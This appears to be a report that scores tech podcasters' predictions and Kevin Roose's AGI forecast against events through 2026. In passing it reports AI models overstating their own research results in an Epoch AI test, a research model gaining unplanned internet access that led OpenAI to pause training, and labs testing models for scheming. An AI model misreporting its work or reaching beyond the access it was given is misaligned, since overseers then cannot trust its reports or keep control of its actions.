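### A worked example: the $100 billion meme coin

Roose's high-confidence prediction for 2025 was that a newly released meme coin would briefly reach a market value of $100 billion before crashing. A meme coin is a cryptocurrency with little purpose beyond a joke or a celebrity's name. Its market value is the price of one coin multiplied by the number in circulation.

Roose had a candidate within weeks, when Trump launched a coin on 17 January 2025, three days before his inauguration. It peaked at around $15 billion and had fallen to just over $1 billion by December, according to Hard Fork (2025). Roose claimed a win "in spirit", but Newton pointed out that he had got 15 percent of the way there and gave him an F.

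Roose's plea has some merit. A new coin did appear, soar and collapse, and the $15 billion figure is the stricter of two valuations because it counts only the 200 million coins in circulation, out of a planned one billion. Counting all one billion at the peak price of about $75 gives roughly $75 billion.

That is still short of $100 billion, and the threshold matters. Meme coins had been soaring and crashing for years, so without it Roose would have been predicting more of the same. An independent grader would therefore side with Newton. Roose's high confidence is harder to defend than the prediction itself, because he expected a brand-new coin to reach $100 billion within a year when no meme coin had ever done so. Dogecoin, the largest, had peaked at around $90 billion in 2021.

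### Newton's perfect year

Roose's other two predictions for 2025 also failed. Apple did not buy Snap, the company behind Snapchat, though Newton called it a "pretty good prediction" and offered his sympathy. OpenAI did not declare that it had achieved AGI. That was Roose's low-confidence prediction, and he said he had never thought it very probable.

Newton claimed three out of three for the same year. He had predicted with high confidence that a culture war over AI would begin, with medium confidence that Waymo's driverless taxis would go mainstream, and with low confidence that X would merge with xAI. The merger happened in March. As evidence of the culture war, he could point to a congressman's subpoenas to 16 technology companies and Trump's executive order against "woke AI". The Waymo prediction was more doubtful. Newton had suggested that Saturday Night Live might do a sketch about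 Waymo, which it didn't, but Jeopardy had included a question about it. Roose objected that Waymo was still mostly a California phenomenon. He then conceded the point, but still scored Newton 2.5 out of 3.

"Go mainstream" is too vague to score under this report's rules, so Newton scored two out of two. His predictions were also easier than Roose's. The culture war had "seemed obvious" to him, and he conceded on air that a perfect score can mean a forecaster hasn't taken much risk. Roose preferred to predict single dramatic events with a deadline. Most takeovers that people speculate about don't happen in any given year, so someone who predicts them will usually score lower than someone who predicts that a visible trend will continue.

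But Newton's own results varied from year to year. In 2023 he predicted on the show that Meta's Threads would overtake X in daily users, that Google would mostly catch up with OpenAI, and that Apple's Vision Pro headset would revive interest in the metaverse. A year later, in Platformer, he marked the Google prediction half right and the other two wrong. For the next year's predictions he claimed three out of three. His written lists were longer, and their results were steadier. By his own marking he got six of ten right for 2024 and nine of fifteen for 2025, with several more mixed.

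The Google prediction was also hard for outsiders to grade. The hosts' Manifold market on it, *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, required Google's best model to be "roughly equivalent" to OpenAI's and its products to have "cut into" ChatGPT's share of the market. Traders agreed that the models were close but not on what the second condition meant, and several stopped betting because the criteria were so loose.

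### The 2026 predictions in December 2026

By early December, the hosts had not reached the time of year when they usually review their predictions. They have left Hard Fork, so any review of the 2026 set would be on their new podcast, Machine Gods.

Roose's high-confidence prediction was that an AI company would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one in the 25 years since. Roose mentioned reports that Google DeepMind was working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He was right about the problem, but OpenAI solved it. On 8 September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof that the equations can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents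 had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The prediction was correct and is the most impressive of the ten, despite two possible quibbles. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen. Whoever deserves the credit, an AI company's system has a valid proof. Roose also said the problem would be "officially" solved, and the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. No solution found in 2026 could have met that standard by December, and Roose had said the companies didn't care about the money.

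Roose's medium-confidence prediction was that a primarily AI-generated work would be nominated for an Emmy, Grammy, Oscar or Tony. He pointed to at least six AI or AI-assisted artists who had recently reached the Billboard charts, and to the film academy's decision that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances. Newton replied that the people who vote on film awards fear for their jobs and won't applaud the technology that threatens them. He thought a Grammy was more likely, eventually, because musicians already rely so heavily on software. The prediction is still open, and it will be hard to score because lists of nominees don't record how much of a work AI generated and Roose didn't define "primarily". The next Oscar nominations are due in January 2027, too late to count.

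Roose predicted with low confidence that Apple would replace Tim Cook with a chief executive from outside the company. He put the chance at "maybe 20%" and suggested the designer Jony Ive, Airbnb's Brian Chesky and, at under 1 percent, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He also said that Cook would very likely step down in 2026 and that John Ternus, Apple's head of hardware engineering, was the reported front-runner. In April 2026 Apple announced that Cook would become executive chairman and that Ternus would succeed him in September, so Roose's prediction of an outsider was wrong.

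Newton's low-confidence prediction did better. He said OpenAI would retire Sora, its app for making videos from text, and in March 2026 the company announced it was shutting the app down. Roose had doubted that OpenAI would give up on the technology, because Disney had just signed a deal to use it.

The hosts also discussed whether the AI boom would collapse in 2026, but gave no confidence levels. Roose expected some turmoil but no crash on the scale of the dot-com bust, and none had come by early December. He added that companies selling software by subscription might struggle because their customers could use AI to build their own. In early February, new tools from Anthropic raised a similar fear among investors, and software shares fell steeply. The fall doesn't prove that customers were leaving, so that prediction was partly correct at most.

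### Did his confidence mean anything?

Of the ten predictions in the table, two were correct, six were wrong, one is still open and one is too vague to score. None was close to certain when Roose made it, and none was simply a joke, although he didn't believe the Apple prediction and named Murati mainly for fun.

Roose's high-confidence predictions came true no more often than his low-confidence ones. He got one of three right in each group, and the only medium-confidence prediction with a clear outcome, that Apple would buy Snap, was wrong. The confidence labels for 2024 are inferred, and swapping two of them would change the comparison.

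Three predictions at each level are too few to show that Roose was overconfident. If "high confidence" meant an 80 percent chance, a forecaster with accurate odds would still get no more than one of three right about one time in ten. If it meant 60 percent, that would happen about one time in three. The 20 percent chance he gave to an outsider at Apple is no easier to judge, since an event with those odds should fail to happen four times out of five.

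The format also favored entertaining predictions over safe ones, since these were holiday episodes of a podcast with a comic tone. "If you're batting a thousand, you're doing it wrong," Roose told Newton. By that standard, six misses are acceptable in an entertaining list, but his high-confidence prediction was supposed to be a safer one, and he used it to predict a record-breaking meme coin.

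## The AGI forecast of March 2025 and what followed

Roose had low confidence in his podcast prediction that OpenAI would declare AGI in 2025. He made a more serious forecast a few months later in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, published in the Times on 14 March 2025. The Oman Observer also ran the article as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. In it, Roose wrote that he used to scoff at the idea of AGI but had come to believe he was wrong.

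### What he claimed

The column opens with eight statements of belief:

1. AI systems have started to surpass humans in several domains, including math, coding and medical diagnosis.
2. Probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly in 2025, one or more AI companies will claim to have created AGI.
3. People will then argue about whether it is "real" AGI, but this mostly won't matter, because humans will be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.
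4. Over the next decade, powerful AI will generate trillions of dollars and shift power toward the nations that control it.
5. Most people and institutions are unprepared, and no level of government has a realistic plan.
6. Hardened skeptics are wrong and give people a false sense of security.
7. Whether AGI turns out to be great or terrible, it raises questions that nobody can yet answer.
8. The time to start preparing is now.

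Roose's forecast that a company would claim to have AGI is different from a forecast that AGI would arrive, since the claim could be false. He dated the arrival itself only in passing, near the end of the column, where he wrote that people should prepare even if AGI came a decade later than he expected, "in 2036, rather than 2026". AGIRecord, an anonymous tracker of AI forecasts, also lists 2026 as his arrival date. By AGI he meant, roughly, a single system able to handle "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do".

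### His three arguments

Roose's first argument was that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos. AI companies, by contrast, were testing their own models for scheming and deception. Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Hassabis had said AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei told Roose that in a year or two there would be a very large number of AI systems much smarter than humans at almost everything.

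He then pointed to how fast the models were improving. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a standard model, scored 9 percent on a set of extremely hard competition math problems. Several months later OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, and it scored 74 percent. Software engineers told Roose that AI did most of their coding. He had made a related case in January 2025 in The Star's *When AI passes this test, look out*, a column about Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of roughly 3,000 very hard questions. According to NextDraft's *Machine Learning Curve*, the exam's creators thought people might soon be unable to write tests hard enough for AI.

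Finally, he argued that preparing too much is safer than preparing too little. Most of the advice he had heard, such as strengthening cybersecurity, modernising the energy supply and teaching AI literacy in schools, was sensible with or without AGI. He thought the greater danger was that people would fail to notice powerful AI until they had lost a job to it or fallen for a scam that used it.

These are decent reasons to expect AGI fairly soon, but they give little support to 2026 in particular. Hassabis's range started in 2028. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, told Roose there was a near-consensus that someone would build AGI "this decade", which allows several more years. Of the insiders Roose cited, only Amodei gave a date consistent with 2026. Roose himself pointed out that the argument for preparing applies to almost any date.

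### Interested insiders and a loose definition

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, had criticized Roose before the column appeared. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, he wrote that an essay about building apps with AI coding tools, like so many of Roose's essays, "promises imminent revolution". In *The AI backlash backlash*, the technology critic Max Read complained that some of the people driving a new wave of enthusiasm relied on "vibes and rumors and words from sources", quoting Roose and the Times columnist Ezra Klein as examples.

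Read developed the argument in an interview with CJR, *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025). He said AGI has no widely accepted definition with a measurable component, so nobody can say when it has arrived. He also thought journalists who adopt the industry's term help its companies raise money. OpenAI had a particular interest in the word, because its contract with Microsoft let it end the relationship once its board declared AGI. Read thought reporters could drop the term and still take AI seriously.

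Roose anticipated the complaint about self-interest in the column. He conceded that executives stand to profit from hype and might exaggerate, but said independent experts were saying similar things. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden administration's top AI expert.

That is a good answer to the charge that his sources were all selling something, but a weaker one to the charge that he picked them. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who in aggregate gave a 50 percent chance that a system would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. "All tasks" is a tougher standard than Roose's, which explains some of the gap, but the typical researcher was clearly much less excited than his insiders. AI has since advanced faster than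 the survey suggested, so Roose was right to give weight to the insiders' warnings.

He had less of an answer to questions about his definition of AGI, which doesn't say which tasks count, how many make "almost all", or whether the human used for comparison is an average person or an expert. He thought arguments about the definition mostly wouldn't matter. That may be true for someone deciding whether to prepare, but the missing details make the forecast very hard to score.

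### Did OpenAI claim AGI?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

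When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. He noted that Altman and Brockman were both already describing the launch as a moment people might later see as AGI's arrival.

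Brockman wasn't the first technology executive to say AGI was here. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* cites a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford said it had arrived. They argued that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

The score therefore depends on who has to make the claim.

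| What counts as a company claiming AGI | First known case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An executive says AGI exists, in any setting | 2023 | Trivial, since it happened before the column |
| A company's president says so at its own product launch | 3 September 2026 | Correct |
| A company says so in its own name | None by early December 2026 | Still open until the end of 2027 |

Roose's forecast is still open. He wrote that companies would claim AGI, and the fairest reading is the strictest one, that the claim must come from the company itself. Brockman, when asked directly, kept his own opinion separate from OpenAI's position. There is a real case for a looser reading, because Roose wrote "claim" and not "formally declare", and Brockman was speaking at a launch as the company's president. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, also reported that OpenAI itself said Astra likely marked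 the onset of AGI. That is about as close as a company can come without claiming AGI, but "likely" falls short of a claim to have built it.

### Did the definitions matter?

Roose was right that people would argue about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, according to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse how general a system is with how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good, so on that view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, who researched AGI before companies took up the term, thinks today's systems fall short because they need the whole internet to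 learn what they know.

Roose's prediction is partly correct. The debate over the definition of AGI happened, but it is harder to judge whether the arguments "mostly" didn't matter, because "mostly" has no measure. The definition mattered a great deal while a contract between two huge companies depended on it, but that was over by September 2026. OpenAI restricted Astra's release because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company would have made the same decision whatever anyone called the model. The evidence so far favors Roose's view that little depended on the debate.

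### Had AGI arrived by December 2026?

The best evidence for Roose's date comes from mathematics. By the end of November, AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes them better than nearly every human in at least one demanding field.

They also improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. Six months later, OpenAI reported 98.6 percent for Astra, against 7.8 percent for its previous best model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Franzen notes that OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, while rivals may have used other setups. The setup can change scores considerably. In ARC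 Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one, which is still far above the under 1 percent that frontier models scored eight months earlier.

The best model tested in Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) scored 8 percent on the full exam. xAI's Grok 4 reached 44.4 percent later that year, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The early scores were low partly because the organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* explains. The improvement since then is real, but the exam's questions have fixed answers, unlike most tasks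 at work.

The models looked weaker on open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. These results are evidence against AGI if the term means matching the best human researchers, but weaker evidence against AGI as Roose defines it, since most people couldn't invent a training method either.

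Everyday tasks are a better test of that definition. Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks OpenAI gave it from OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, the ability Brockman connected with the start of the AGI era. According to Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted in late November that AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the next year. Plenty of teenagers can pick up an unfamiliar game and finish it, so if Erdil was right that AI could not yet do this, it lacked a fairly ordinary mental ability.

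The leaders of Google DeepMind also placed AGI in the future. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029, which is within the range he gave before Roose's column. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is close to Roose's definition, so his forecast implies that AGI in roughly Roose's sense had not yet arrived.

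Brockman disagrees with them and has as much inside information as they do, but unlike them, he has a model to sell. Roose's forecast of when AGI would arrive could still come true in the few weeks left of 2026, but it probably won't. If Legg's odds are about right, the forecast will most likely be off by only about a year, which would still make Roose much more accurate than the typical researcher in the survey.

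A bolder forecast that Roose covered in April 2025 is also still open. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". According to Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Government plans and voluntary brakes

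Roose's claim that there was "no realistic plan at any level of government" described March 2025, so it isn't strictly a forecast. It was a fair description of Washington then and for a long time afterward. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump removed barriers to AI development in January 2025, tried to stop the states from regulating it that December, and was embracing some regulation by March 2026. OpenAI submitted Astra for government review before its release, but under what Forlini describes as a voluntary agreement, whose details neither side has published. Congress had several serious bills by December 2026 but had passed none of them. "At any level" was too sweeping, though, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

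He also wrote that leading AI companies seemed unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily" with hundreds of billions of dollars going into new models. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing.

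The prediction is partly correct. Taken literally, it failed, but both pauses were short. Astra came out about two weeks after OpenAI announced the first pause, and the company had released GPT-6.2 by November. The money has kept companies racing, as Roose reasoned it would.

His worry that most people wouldn't notice powerful AI until it hurt them is too vague to score, but the public seems to have noticed sooner than he feared. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* introduced its interview with him by listing subjects people had discussed constantly in 2026, including job losses and human extinction. Some critics, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the extinction talk draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. This objection doesn't depend on whether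 Roose's dates were right.

### *The AGI Chronicles*

In *The AGI Chronicles*, published in the fall of 2026, Roose wrote about AI's rise partly as history, drawing on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In his 2025 column, he had written that people were losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence. In the book, according to Kirkus Reviews, he treats that monopoly as having ended. This is a stronger claim, but it isn't quite a claim that AGI has arrived, because a system can break the monopoly without matching people at almost everything.

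His language about danger also became harsher. In March 2025 he thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be great or terrible. In an October 2026 interview, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he said of AI, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." The remark contains no probability or date, so it can't be scored.

The publisher's description of *The AGI Chronicles* on The Portobello Bookshop's website says that only a few hundred people fully understand "how short the timelines are", without saying how short. It also reuses the column's line that governments and corporations find the importance of powerful AI obvious, but changes the "huge sums" they are spending to trillions of dollars. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) introduced AGI to listeners as AI that can write its own recipe, draft a contract and drive a car, a much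 less demanding definition than the one in Roose's column.

Roose is not known to have withdrawn or changed the 2026 date. He still lists the column among his notable work on his website, where he describes it as explaining why people should take "the possibility of transformative AI" seriously. That is the safest of the column's claims, and it would hold even if AGI did not arrive until 2036.
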